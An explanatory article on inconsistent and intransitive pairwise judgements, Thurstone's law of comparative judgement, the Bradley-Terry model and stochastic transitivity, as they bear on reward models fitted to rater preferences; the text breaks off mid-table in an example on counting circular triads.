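# Inconsistent and intransitive pairwise judgements, and what they mean for a reward model fitted to non-expert preferences

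## Pairwise judgements and the three ways they can conflict

A pairwise comparison is a judgement of which of two items has more of some attribute, or of which one the judge prefers. For example, a rater might watch three clips, A, B and C, of a simulated one-legged robot learning to hop. Each clip lasts a second or two. The rater sees them side by side in pairs (A and B, B and C, A and C) and picks the better clip in each pair. An engineer then wants to turn these choices into a score that a learning program can try to raise.

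Each clip shows a trajectory segment, a short sequence of an agent's observations and actions. The agent here is the program that controls the robot. The score comes from a reward model, a learned function that assigns a number to behaviour. Engineers fit this model to the raters' answers so that preferred clips score higher, then train the agent to maximise its score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this method to train simulated robots, including a hopper like the one above, and agents that play Atari games.

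Their raters were non-experts in a fairly narrow sense. They were paid contractors who knew neither the simulated environments nor the learning algorithm, and who had a one- or two-sentence description of each task. For the hopper, the first priority was for the robot's centre to move right. If two clips were "roughly tied" on that, the clip with the higher centre won. Contractors could also answer "tie" or "can't tell". They judged several hundred to several thousand pairs per task, averaging 3 to 5 seconds per pair.

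### Why raters compare instead of scoring

Christiano and colleagues asked contractors to compare clips rather than score each one because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Their controlled test of the two formats, however, used a program that knew the true reward in place of a human. In that test, comparisons did much better than scores on the robot tasks, and neither format did consistently better on the Atari games.

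In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings twice, once by rating them from 1 to 5 and once by comparing them in pairs. Agreement between the experts, measured by Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalised the number of judgements, so the larger number of comparisons (45,900, against 3,750 ratings) does not fully explain the difference.

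Comparing can also be quicker than rating. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures, people finished a page about 6 seconds sooner when they compared clips than when they rated them. The rank correlation between the resulting scores was only 0.44, however, so the two methods did not quite measure the same thing. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) adds that comparing is simple and nobody has to calibrate a scale, which matters for untrained raters. Two people who both think A is better than B give the same answer, even if one rates everything between 6 and 8 and the other uses the whole range.

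Pairwise comparisons have no zero point. Cattelan (2012) points out in *Models for Paired Comparison Data* that two people can give identical answers to every pair even if one likes all the items and the other dislikes them all. Likewise, a rater's ranking of three hopper clips doesn't show whether the hopper fell in all three.

Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture on training language models, reports that almost everyone still trains on pairwise rankings, reduced to a chosen and a rejected answer, and keeps ratings as supplementary data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the format remains common because it is simple and fits naturally with probabilistic models of choice. It also cautions that the labels are judgements people make under instructions and time pressure, and that two reasonable raters may disagree.

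### Inconsistency, disagreement and intransitivity

A rater is inconsistent when they give conflicting judgements of the same pair. In the table below, one rater judges the three hopper clips in the morning and again in the afternoon, and each cell shows the winner.

| Rater and session | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, morning | A | B | A |
| Rater 1, afternoon | B | B | A |

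The rater has reversed their preference between A and B. The judgements within each session are still transitive, ranking A-B-C in the morning and B-A-C in the afternoon, and there is only one rater, so this is not a disagreement between raters.

Disagreement is a conflict between raters over one pair. These two never contradict themselves, and each has a clear ranking:

| Rater and session | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? |
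|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, morning | A | B | A |
| Rater 1, afternoon | A | B | A |
| Rater 2, morning | B | B | A |
| Rater 2, afternoon | B | B | A |

Intransitivity needs three pairs. A set of preferences is transitive if preferring A to B and B to C always goes with preferring A to C, and intransitive if it does not. Here both raters repeat themselves perfectly and agree about everything, yet no ranking fits their answers:

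| Rater and session | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, morning | A | B | C |
| Rater 1, afternoon | A | B | C |
| Rater 2, morning | A | B | C |
| Rater 2, afternoon | A | B | C |

Raters who follow the hopper instructions without making a mistake can still produce a loop like that. Suppose the robot's centre travels 50 cm in clip A, 55 cm in B and 60 cm in C, the robot rides highest in A and lowest in C, and a rater treats distances within 7 cm of each other as roughly tied. A and B tie on distance, so A wins on height. B and C also tie, so B wins on height. A and C differ by 10 cm, so C wins on distance. These measurements are invented, but the contractors were given this rule, and anyone who applied it to these clips with the same tolerance would produce the same loop every time.

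Someone who sees only the totals cannot tell the inconsistent rater from the two who disagree, because in both tables A beats B half the time and the other pairs are unanimous. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove more generally that no number of anonymous two-way answers can show whether an even split on a pair comes from noise that all raters share, two groups that consistently disagree, or raters who see no difference but have to choose.

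Asking the same rater twice gets part of the way. Saravanan and colleagues code the two possible answers as +1 and −1, take each rater's average answer to the pair, and call the variance of those averages across raters τ, the persistent disagreement. If $D_{\text{diff}}$ is the chance that two different raters give opposite answers, and $D_{\text{same}}$ the chance that one rater does so when asked twice, then

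$$D_{\text{diff}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

If everyone is guessing, two raters disagree half the time and a rater contradicts their own earlier answer half the time, so τ is 0. If half the raters always choose A and the other half always choose B, two raters still disagree half the time, but no rater contradicts an earlier answer, so τ is 1. Repeating the question can't distinguish hidden ties from guessing; only a "tie" or "can't tell" option can. The formula assumes that a rater's second answer is independent of the first, given the rater's stable preferences. Raters who remember their earlier answer and stick to it will make their preferences look more stable than they are.

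An engineer also can't count on removing inconsistency by dismissing a few bad raters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) analyses one dataset using a looser measure, which is how much a person's answers vary within one theme. Instability on this measure varied continuously across the raters, with no separate cluster of unreliable ones.

### What psychophysics adds

Psychophysics is the branch of psychology that measures how physical stimuli relate to the sensations they produce. Gustav Fechner named the field and set out many of its classical methods in 1860. Experimenters in the field have long expected a person to judge the same pair of stimuli differently on different occasions, and they measure how often the person gives each answer.

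One standard procedure is the method of constant stimuli. The experimenter chooses a fixed standard and a set of comparison values around it, presents the standard with each comparison many times in random order, and asks which is larger. In an experiment from *Difference thresholds in 3D space depend on perceived size, not depth*, the standard was an object 3.5 cm or 6.5 cm long. Participants compared each standard with twelve other lengths, six shorter and six longer, in steps of 1.75% (about 0.6 mm for the small standard), and picked the larger object.

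The share of "larger" answers rises with the comparison's size, in an S-shaped curve from near zero to near one. The just noticeable difference is commonly measured as the difference between the size at which people choose the comparison half the time and the size at which they choose it three quarters of the time. In an example from *Psychometric functions for temporal discrimination*, the curve for durations crosses 50% at 500 milliseconds and 75% at 576.9, so the just noticeable difference is 76.9 milliseconds. A second curve, drawn on a logarithmic scale of time and indistinguishable from the first by eye, gives 90.8 milliseconds. The just noticeable difference therefore depends partly on which curve the analyst fits.

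Accuracy rises smoothly as the difference between two items grows, with no threshold at the just noticeable difference, despite its name. When two items differ by exactly one just noticeable difference, a person picks the larger one three times in four. If the answers are independent, that person will contradict an earlier answer on 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 37.5%, of repeats. This much inconsistency is normal even when the person is attentive and the items really do differ.

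An experimenter can check judgements of length with a ruler, but no instrument measures how well a robot hops. The scale has to come from the proportion of judgements that favour one hop over another. Thurstone's law of comparative judgement, published in 1927, made this possible.

### Circular triads and majority cycles

Once answers come with probabilities, "the rater's judgements form a loop" can mean two quite different things.

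A circular triad is a set of three answers, one for each pair, that form a loop, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Two of the eight ways to answer three pairs are loops (one in each direction), so a rater who tosses a coin for every pair will produce a circular triad a quarter of the time. A rater who truly holds the order A-B-C, but slips on each pair independently with probability 0.1, will also produce some. The loop A over B, B over C, C over A takes one slip and has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. The reverse loop takes two slips and has probability 0.009, so this rater will produce a circular triad 9% of the time.

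In a majority cycle, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each more than half the time. The rater who slips has no such cycle, because over many repeats A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each 90% of the time. Collecting more answers makes that rater's order clearer, but it only confirms a true majority cycle.

Even so, a majority cycle does not prove that anyone ever held a circular preference. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a student who repeatedly offers an adviser a choice between two of three meeting places. Over 30 offers of each pair, the adviser picks A over B 20 times, B over C 20 times, and C over A 20 times. The student suspects irrationality. In fact the adviser teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place. On any given day the places have a perfectly good order by distance:

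| Day | Order | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Wednesday | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Friday | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | none | A (2 of 3) | B (2 of 3) | C (2 of 3) |

Regenwetter and colleagues use the story to separate variability, where a person wants different things at different times, from structurally inconsistent preferences. Single answers could also have misled the student, because asking about A and B on Monday, B and C on Wednesday, and A and C on Friday would have yielded a circular triad.

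If the three days are replaced with three people, the table becomes Condorcet's paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* presents with the same three rankings. Each person's preferences are transitive, but the two-thirds majorities form a cycle. A cycle that comes from pooling people's preferences in this way is called a Condorcet cycle. Disagreement among raters who are each consistent and transitive can therefore be enough to put a cycle into a reward model's pooled data. The hopper rule with its rough ties also produces a cycle, but in that case the cycle is already present in the judgements of each rater who follows the rule.

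### One number per item

A reward model usually gives each item a single number, called a scalar reward. If A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C. A scalar reward therefore cannot fully capture cyclic preferences, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) observes.

Other conflicts do much less harm. A reward model generally predicts the probability of a choice from the gap between two scores, so it can fit a rater who picks clip A over clip B three times in four by giving A a moderately higher score. It can also fit an even split between raters who consistently prefer A and raters who consistently prefer B by giving the clips equal scores, but that treats the clips as equally good, which none of these raters believe.

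A classical theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern guarantees a single utility function for anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions, including transitivity. Lambert judges that essentially none of these conditions holds for the human feedback that engineers collect. Preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, have many dimensions and can be intransitive. Lambert does not say how often each problem occurs, and the problems do not all do the same damage. One number per item can absorb some of these conflicts and can fit others only by misdescribing what the raters prefer, while no set of numbers can reproduce the rest.

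## Thurstone's law of comparative judgement

In the 1920s Louis Thurstone taught psychophysics at the University of Chicago. He asked students which of two offences was more serious, or which of two nationalities they would rather associate with, instead of having them compare lifted weights. Each question produced a table with a proportion for every pair. In *The Measurement of Value*, he recalls working for many months on a theory that would fit the whole table, so that he could reconstruct any erased entries. The equation he found, the law of comparative judgement, turns the proportion of times a person picks one item over another into a distance between the two.

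### From impressions to distances

Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* begins with a judge and an attribute. The attribute can be anything that one item may have more of than another, such as weight, quality of handwriting or, for the clips in the previous section, how well a robot hops.

A rater who watches a clip forms an impression of how good the hopping is, which Thurstone calls the discriminal process. He chose a neutral name because the mathematics is the same whether the process is mental, neural or chemical. He infers that the impression fluctuates, because people give different answers about the same pair on different occasions. The most common impression sets the clip's scale value, $S$. The standard deviation of the impressions around that value is the clip's discriminal dispersion, $\sigma$, which is large when the clip is hard to judge.

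When the rater compares clips 1 and 2, each clip produces one impression. The gap between these two impressions is the discriminal difference. If it is positive the rater picks clip 1, and if it is negative the rater picks clip 2. Over many repeats the discriminal differences form a normal distribution, whose mean is the gap between the scale values. Its standard deviation follows from the usual rule for the difference of two correlated quantities. The proportion of choices that go to clip 1 is the part of this distribution above zero, so it depends only on how many standard deviations separate the mean from zero. That gives the law:

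$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

- $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the scale values of the two clips.
- $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are their discriminal dispersions.
- $x_{12}$ is the number that a table of the normal curve gives for the observed proportion. It is 0 when the rater picks clip 1 half the time, 0.71 at 76%, 1.00 at 84%, and negative below 50%.
- $r$ is the correlation between the two impressions' deviations within one judgement.

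Thurstone saw two opposite influences on the correlation $r$. A rater in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both clips, which makes $r$ positive. Contrast makes $r$ negative, because an unusually good impression of one clip makes the other look worse. If the gap between the clips and their dispersions stay the same, a rater picks the better clip more often when $r$ is higher. For example, if two clips are 1 apart and both have a dispersion of 1, the rater picks the better clip 76% of the time when $r$ is 0 and 84% of the time when $r$ is 0.5.

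The law does not allow a "tie" or "can't tell" answer, though the contractors who judged the hopper could give either. Thurstone required the judge to choose, and assumed that even the smallest difference between two impressions decides the choice. He thought this assumption was probably not quite right for very small differences, but ignored the effect.

### Inconsistency supplies the unit

The impressions have no natural unit. In *A Mental Unit of Measurement*, Thurstone proposes using the dispersion of one standard stimulus, which reflects how inconsistently the rater perceives it. Two clips are then a distance of 1 apart if they differ by one standard deviation of the rater's impressions of the standard clip.

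If a rater picks A over B every time, the proportion is 100%, $x_{AB}$ is infinite, and the law gives no finite distance between them. The answers show that A is better but not by how much. Mosteller (1951) likewise says in *Remarks on the Method of Paired Comparisons* that the impressions of two stimuli with different scale values must sometimes come out in the wrong order "if we are to build anything more than a rank-order scale".

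If a rater always prefers clip A to clip C, comparisons with other clips can sometimes still give a finite distance between them. For example, if the rater wavers between A and B and between B and C, the distance from A to C is the sum of those two finite distances. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) gives the general condition for the related Bradley-Terry model, taken from a 1957 paper by Ford. However one divides the items into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten some item in the other at least once. Otherwise the best-fitting scores grow without limit.

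Proportions close to 0 or 1 cause trouble too, because a small error in the proportion becomes a large error in the distance. Moving from 98% to 99% adds more to $x$ than moving from 50% to 60%. According to Mosteller, the usual remedy was to leave out any value of $x$ beyond about 2 (roughly 98%).

### The five Cases

The complete form of the law has more unknowns than equations, no matter how many pairs are compared, because each new pair adds one observed proportion but also one unknown correlation. Thurstone therefore set out five Cases, each with stronger assumptions than the last.

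| Case | Judgements | Assumptions | Distance $S_1 - S_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One person, who judges each pair many times | $r$ is the same for all pairs | $x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}$ |
| II | A group, in which each person judges each pair once | As in Case I, and impressions are normal across the group | The same |
| III | As in Case II | Also, $r = 0$ | $x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}$ |
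| IV | As in Case II | Also, the dispersions are nearly equal | About $0.707\,x_{12}(\sigma_1 + \sigma_2)$ |
| V | As in Case II | Also, the dispersions are all equal | $1.414\,x_{12}$, with the common dispersion as the unit |

Case I needs at least five items. Five items make ten pairs, and one item sets the zero point and the unit. That leaves nine unknowns: four scale values, four dispersions and the correlation. Case IV needs four items, which make six pairs for six unknowns. Case IV exists only because its equations are linear, which made them easier to solve by hand.

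Case V can work with three items, because the three pairs have to determine only two distances. Thurstone thought it suitable for "rather coarse scaling" and warned against assuming equal dispersions without an experimental test. Mosteller showed that the correlation need not be zero, as long as it is the same for every pair, because a constant correlation changes only the unit of the scale. He also noted that one person who makes every comparison several times can replace the group.

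### Three clips in Case V

Suppose one rater judges the three hopper clips many times and picks A over B 76% of the time and B over C 69% of the time. The normal table gives 0.706 for 76% and 0.496 for 69%. Multiplying each by 1.414 puts A 1.00 above B and B 0.70 above C, so A lies 1.70 above C.

The rater has not yet compared A with C, but Case V already predicts the result. Dividing 1.70 by 1.414 gives 1.202, which corresponds to 88.5% in the normal table. Thurstone wanted to reconstruct missing entries of this kind.

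If the rater then picks A over C only 80% of the time, the three proportions no longer fit one scale exactly. On its own, 80% would put A and C 1.19 apart, which is 0.51 less than the sum of the other two distances. The standard solution sets each item's scale value to the average of its distances from all the items, counting its distance from itself as zero. Mosteller proved that this minimises the total squared error in the distances. Here it shortens the A–B and B–C distances by 0.17 each and lengthens the A–C distance by 0.17. The fitted scale predicts proportions of 72%, 65% and 83%, but the observed proportions were 76%, 69% and 80%. All three predictions are slightly wrong, and the errors can't be detected from the scale values alone.

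### The Bradley–Terry model

Most people who now fit scores to pairwise comparisons use a close relative of Case V. Ernst Zermelo described it in 1928 in work on chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In the Bradley–Terry model each item has a positive strength $\pi$, and the probability of choosing A over B is A's share of their combined strength:

$$p_{AB} = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A + \pi_B}$$

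If each item's score is the logarithm of its strength, the log-odds of choosing A over B are A's score minus B's. The choice probability in this model is therefore a logistic function of the difference in scores, whereas Case V uses the cumulative normal function.

In the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply along a chain. A rater who picks A over B 76% of the time gives odds of 76 to 24, or 3.17 to 1. For B over C, the odds are 69 to 31, or 2.23 to 1. The predicted odds on A over C are 3.17 × 2.23, or 7.05 to 1, which is 87.6%. Case V gave 88.5%, but its scores are in different units. A and B are 1.00 apart in Case V and 1.15 apart in Bradley–Terry.

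Both models can also be derived from Thurstone's account of judgement, in which a rater compares two fluctuating impressions and picks the larger. If the fluctuations are normal, the result is Case V. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) describes an earlier proof by Holman and Marley that the result is Bradley–Terry if the fluctuations follow a double exponential distribution, which has a longer tail on the high side. Thurstone probably didn't consider this distribution, because it became prominent in statistics only in 1928, the year after he published his law.

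Hamilton and colleagues report a possible reason for choosing between the two models. Suppose an impression arises from many small sensations. If it is their average, it will be roughly normally distributed. If it is the strongest of them, it will follow an extreme-value distribution, which for many kinds of sensation is the double exponential. I don't think it's obvious which better describes someone judging a robot's hop, and in practice the fitted models are usually very similar.

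In this version of both models, the fluctuations have the same spread for every item. Replacing the normal curve with the logistic one therefore does not account for a clip that is harder to judge than the rest.

### Ambiguous items look closer than they are

Suppose two clips have true scale values 1 apart, and a rater's impressions of them are uncorrelated. If both dispersions are 1, the standard deviation of the difference is √2, and the rater picks the better clip 76% of the time. If one clip is ambiguous and has a dispersion of 3, the standard deviation rises to √10, or 3.16, and the rater picks the better clip only about 62% of the time.

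An engineer who assumes Case V will read that 62% as a distance of 0.45, less than half the true gap. This underestimate gives the ambiguous clip too little credit if it is the better of the two and too much if it is the worse.

Researchers before Thurstone had built scales for handwriting and children's drawings on the principle that differences are equal if judges notice them equally often. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone gives a counterexample with three handwriting specimens, A, B and C, of increasing ambiguity. Each specimen's dispersion, the spread in its perceived quality, is 1.5 times that of the one before. He places B above A by A's dispersion, and C above B by B's dispersion. Judges then prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time, although the second gap is 1.5 times the first.

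Ambiguity can have ordinary causes. Thurstone's *Psychophysical Analysis* gives the example of a specimen in beautiful but unusual handwriting, or in a foreign language, where judges may react to something other than the quality of the handwriting. A clip in which the hopper moves fast but looks about to fall might be similarly ambiguous.

One ambiguous item does not necessarily distort the whole scale. In the second part of his *Remarks*, Mosteller (1951) showed that if a single item has an unusual dispersion, the customary Case V solution still spaces all the others correctly. That solution uses a full table, in which judges compare every item with every other. The result no longer holds if raters compare A and B only with an ambiguous clip C and never with each other. If C's dispersion is 3, Case V would shrink a true gap of 1 between A and B to 0.45, even though neither is ambiguous.

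### Why the law rules out majority cycles

The square root in the law is a standard deviation, so it is positive unless the two impressions always move in perfect step. Otherwise, $S_1 - S_2$ has the same sign as $x_{12}$, which is positive exactly when the rater picks clip 1 more than half the time. In every Case, the clip that the rater picks more often therefore has the higher scale value.

A majority cycle would therefore require each clip to have a higher scale value than the next, all the way around the cycle, which is impossible. Changing the dispersions or correlations changes the size of a majority, but never which clip the majority prefers.

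Individual answers can still form a circular triad. If the rater in the example forms new impressions of the clips for each pair, the Case V probabilities imply that this happens about 13% of the time. It would never happen if the rater kept the same impression of each clip through all three comparisons.

Case V also implies strong stochastic transitivity, which here means that the rater must pick A over C at least as often as they pick A over B, and at least as often as they pick B over C. This is because $x_{AC}$ is the sum of $x_{AB}$ and $x_{BC}$, which are both positive, so it cannot be smaller than either.

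Case III has no such guarantee. If the clips stay where they were, with A 1.00 above B and B 0.70 above C, but C's dispersion rises to 3, the rater still picks A over B 76% of the time, but picks B over C only 59% of the time and A over C about 70%. Case V would predict 82% for the third proportion from the first two. The rater has a consistent order and the gap arises because C is hard to judge, but an engineer who sees 70% might suspect that something is wrong with the rater's preferences.

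He and Natenzon (2023) show in *Moderate Utility* that such departures are limited. If impressions are normally distributed, with any dispersions and correlations, a rater who prefers A to B and B to C must pick A over C more often than the smaller of the proportions for A over B and B over C, unless all three proportions are equal. The example satisfies this limit because 70%, though below 76%, is above 59%.

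Correlations can have the same effect as ambiguity. In an experiment by Tversky and Russo, described by He and Natenzon, prison inmates in Michigan picked the larger of two rectangles. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas. The inmates correctly picked it 85% of the time over the one with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time over the one with a different shape. They split evenly between the two equal rectangles.

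Thurstone's complete law can fit all three proportions with equal dispersions. If impressions of differently shaped rectangles are uncorrelated, a correlation of 0.82 between impressions of the similar ones is enough. Case V and Bradley–Terry cannot fit the proportions, because both models would require 85% in both comparisons with the larger rectangle. The experiment is therefore evidence against an equal spread of differences between impressions for every pair, but not against a single order of size.

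### From one rater to a group

Thurstone derived the law for one observer who judges each pair many times. Few experimenters can collect that many judgements from one person, so Case II replaces the repeats with a group of people who each judge a pair once. The dispersion then includes differences between people as well as one person's fluctuations, so both disagreement and inconsistency, as defined in the previous section, are part of the unit of measurement.

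This step assumes that impressions of each item are normally distributed across the group. Thurstone thought this assumption was probably safe for lifted weights and less certain for handwriting or English composition. He still accepted it for those two for practical purposes, provided the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular elements of the specimen.

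A split of that sort could easily happen with clips. Suppose all raters place A at 1 and B at 0, but a fourth clip, D, shows the hopper doing a somersault, which 60% of raters place at 4 and the other 40% at −4. Within each group, every clip has a dispersion of 1. D then beats B in 60% of judgements and A in 59%. Case V would put A and B less than 0.05 apart based on their results against D, but 1 apart based on their direct comparison, which A wins 76% of the time. D also beats A despite having a lower average value, 0.8, so the majority no longer always prefers the clip with the higher average.

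A Condorcet cycle is a more serious failure because no scale values, dispersions or correlations can reproduce its majority preferences under Case II. The law's exclusion of such cycles rests only on the assumption that nobody will pool the judgements of a group that produces one.

Thurstone deliberately chose difficult material to test whether his law extends from one person's judgements to those of many people. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, he asked 239 undergraduates which of two nationalities or races they would rather associate with, for all 210 pairs of 21 groups. The students had mixed backgrounds, and he did not try to make the sample more uniform. Case V reproduced the 210 proportions with an average error of 0.03. He also put 21 of the pairs on the form twice, and the two proportions for the same pair differed by 0.019 on average, so part of the error was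 noise in the answers.

That is a good fit for a model with only 20 free scale values, though Thurstone left proportions above 0.97 and below 0.03 out of the scaling. The largest average error, 0.06, came from comparisons involving Jews. Jewish students made up 15% of the group and prejudice against them was common among the rest, so Thurstone suspected that attitudes toward Jews were widely spread or even had two separate peaks. The model did worst where the group was probably split, as his warning implied.

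Thurstone's later study, *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, let the dispersions vary. It put the same question to 250 high-school pupils about 13 groups. The average error was 0.0355 with Case V and 0.0249 with Case III. Some improvement was likely because Case III has about twice as many free parameters to fit the same 78 proportions. Attitudes towards Jews again had the largest dispersion. Thurstone calls a large dispersion "ambiguity", but the term can mislead in group data, because pupils who gave opposite answers may each have been quite certain.

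By the 1950s Thurstone had concluded that normality across a group is "almost certainly not valid" for some items. His examples were artichokes, oysters and corn bread, which some people love and others can't stand. He proposed building the scale from each person's repeated judgements and assuming only that a person's own errors are normal. This method can show whether the group's values have one peak or two, but it requires the repeated questioning that Case II was meant to avoid.

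### Is normality a definition?

Thurstone argued that normality is not an assumption for a single observer, because the psychological scale does not exist until someone constructs it. He could therefore space the scale so that the impressions of a stimulus are normally distributed. This works for a single clip, since stretching some parts of a scale and compressing others can turn almost any smooth distribution into a bell curve.

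With several clips, stretching the scale may not work, because the same stretching has to make the impressions of every clip normal. The definition can therefore be tested, and Thurstone says that normality "is not blindly assumed. It is tested for." His test is to construct the scale separately from each stimulus and check that the distances agree. With the three clips, the distance from A to B should be the same whether it is calculated from their direct comparison or from their results against C. In *Psychophysical Analysis* he reports that most of his distributions were reasonably close to normal, but that the normal curve did not fit certain stimuli. A simpler rule, which spaced impressions in inverse proportion to their frequency, failed the same test.

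A test of Case V checks all its assumptions together, so a failed test doesn't identify which one is false. When C's dispersion was 3, Case V predicted 82% and the rater gave 70%, although every impression was normally distributed. Unequal dispersions can therefore look like a failure of normality.

Yellott showed that several different distributions of impressions give exactly the Bradley–Terry probabilities for pairs, so no number of pairwise comparisons could distinguish them. Thurstone's belief that only one form of distribution could give consistent distances was therefore too strong. The normal distribution is an exception, because no other distribution of the same general kind reproduces all its predictions. Pairwise data can therefore, in principle, distinguish Case V from Bradley–Terry.

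Telling the two models apart takes many judgements. In the three-clip example, their predictions for A over C were 88.5% and 87.6%. Even if the engineer knew the other two proportions exactly, the rater would have to compare A with C more than 4,000 times before that difference was twice the standard error. The predictions differ by a much larger factor when the proportions are close to 100%. If a rater picks A over B 99% of the time and B over C 99% of the time, Bradley–Terry predicts that C will beat A about once in 9,800 comparisons, and Case V about once in 600,000. A single careless click for C over A is therefore far stronger evidence against the order under Case V than under Bradley–Terry.

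## Telling noise from a cycle

A rater who sees each pair of hopper clips once and picks A over B, B over C and C over A may have slipped on one pair, or may have a majority cycle. An engineer cannot tell which from one answer per pair. They have to consider choice probabilities, and usually have to ask the rater about the same pairs again.

### Weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity

Stochastic transitivity is a version of transitivity for probabilities. Take any three items, and label them so that the rater picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time. The condition comes in three strengths, which differ in how often the rater must then pick A over C:

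- **Weak:** at least half the time, so $p_{AC} \ge 0.5$.
- **Moderate:** at least as often as the smaller of the other two proportions, so $p_{AC} \ge \min(p_{AB}, p_{BC})$.
- **Strong:** at least as often as the larger of them, so $p_{AC} \ge \max(p_{AB}, p_{BC})$.

These definitions are from *Stochastic Transitivity*, the R Documentation page for a routine that checks tables of choices. The moderate condition used by He and Natenzon is slightly stricter, but no finite amount of data could distinguish the two versions.

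In the table below, the rater picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. Only the proportion for A versus C changes.

| A over C | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 70% | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 55% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 45% | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The last row is a majority cycle, because the rater picks C over A 55% of the time. Apart from ties at 50%, failing the weak condition is the same as having a majority cycle.

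The weak condition doesn't depend on the size of a majority. If a rater picks A over B and B over C 95% of the time each, the weak condition holds even if the rater picks A over C only 51% of the time, whereas the moderate condition requires at least 95%.

Strong stochastic transitivity often fails for reasons unrelated to cycles. He and Natenzon retell a story about a child who cannot choose between a bicycle and a pony. A shopkeeper offers a second bicycle, identical except for a bell. The child always prefers it to the first, but still hesitates between it and the pony. Strong stochastic transitivity would require the child to always choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony, but the moderate condition allows the hesitation.

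Real choices show the same pattern. Female túngara frogs choose mates by their calls, and in one experiment they picked call B over call A in 63% of trials, A over C in 84%, and B over C in only 69%. In another experiment, Caltech students picked a lottery over a plainly worse one 95% of the time, but picked it over a third lottery, which they liked about as much as the worse one, only 78% of the time. Both sets of choices fail the strong condition and pass the moderate one. He and Natenzon cite a 1992 review which found that people often satisfied the weak and moderate conditions and frequently violated the strong one.

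Some authors write "stochastic transitivity" when they mean the strong kind. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2026) reports that more than 70% of triplets violate it in the paper's best predictive model of professional matches in the video game StarCraft II. These triplets need not all be cycles, because the paper's definition also counts cases in which a player does better against the stronger of two opponents than against the weaker one, as C does in the 70% row above.

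### Which models guarantee which condition

| Model | Assumption | Strongest condition it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry and Thurstone's Case V | The choice probability depends only on the gap between two scores | Strong |
| Thurstone's complete law | Impressions are normal, with any dispersions and correlations short of perfect | Moderate |
| A fixed order with errors | Each pair has its own error rate, below 50% | Weak |
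| Mixture model | Each choice follows some transitive ranking, which can vary | None |

Bradley–Terry and Case V guarantee strong stochastic transitivity, and so does any other model that gives each item one score and uses one rule to turn two scores into a probability, provided the probability rises with the first score and falls with the second. Tversky and Russo proved in 1969 that strong stochastic transitivity and models of this type are equivalent. So if a rater's true proportions violate strong stochastic transitivity, replacing the logistic curve with another curve cannot make the model fit, although the scores can still put the items in the right order.

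Thurstone's complete law guarantees less because the spread of the differences can vary from pair to pair, though only within limits. The gap from A to C is the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C, while the spread for A and C is at most the sum of the other two spreads. The ratio of gap to spread for A and C is therefore at least as large as the smaller of the other two ratios, and the same is true of the proportions.

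A fixed order with errors has no such limit. A rater with error rates of 5%, 5% and 45% would pick A over B and B over C 95% of the time each, but A over C only 55% of the time. The mixture model can fail even the weak condition, as the adviser with three meeting places did.

Careless answers do not change any of this if they are equally common for every pair. Suppose the rater in the 70% row answers a tenth of all questions at random. The proportions of 60%, 80% and 70% become 59%, 77% and 68%, which pass and fail the same conditions as before.

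### Counting circular triads

All three conditions concern probabilities, which an engineer can estimate only from repeated answers. In 1940 Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published a measure, the number of circular triads $d$, that needs only one answer per pair.

There is no need to check each triad for a loop. Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker (1995), in *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices*, list the eight possible results for three items. In the six transitive results, one item wins both of its comparisons, another wins one, and the third wins none. In the two loops, each item wins once. Every transitive triad therefore has exactly one double winner. An item that the rater chose $a_i$ times is the double winner in $\binom{a_i}{2}$ triads, one for each pair of items it beat. Subtracting all of these from the total number of triads leaves the loops:

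$$d = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \binom{a_i}{2}$$

One of Kendall and Babington Smith's own examples was a dog choosing between six foods. R Documentation's *Circular Triads (Intransitive Cycles)* reproduces the choices:

| Food | Chosen over | Times chosen | Triads as double winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meat | Biscuit, chocolate, pear, cheese | 4 | 6 |
| Chocolate | Biscuit, apple, pear, cheese | 4 | 6 |
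| Biscuit | Apple, pear | 2 | 1 |
| Pear | Apple, cheese | 2 | 1 |
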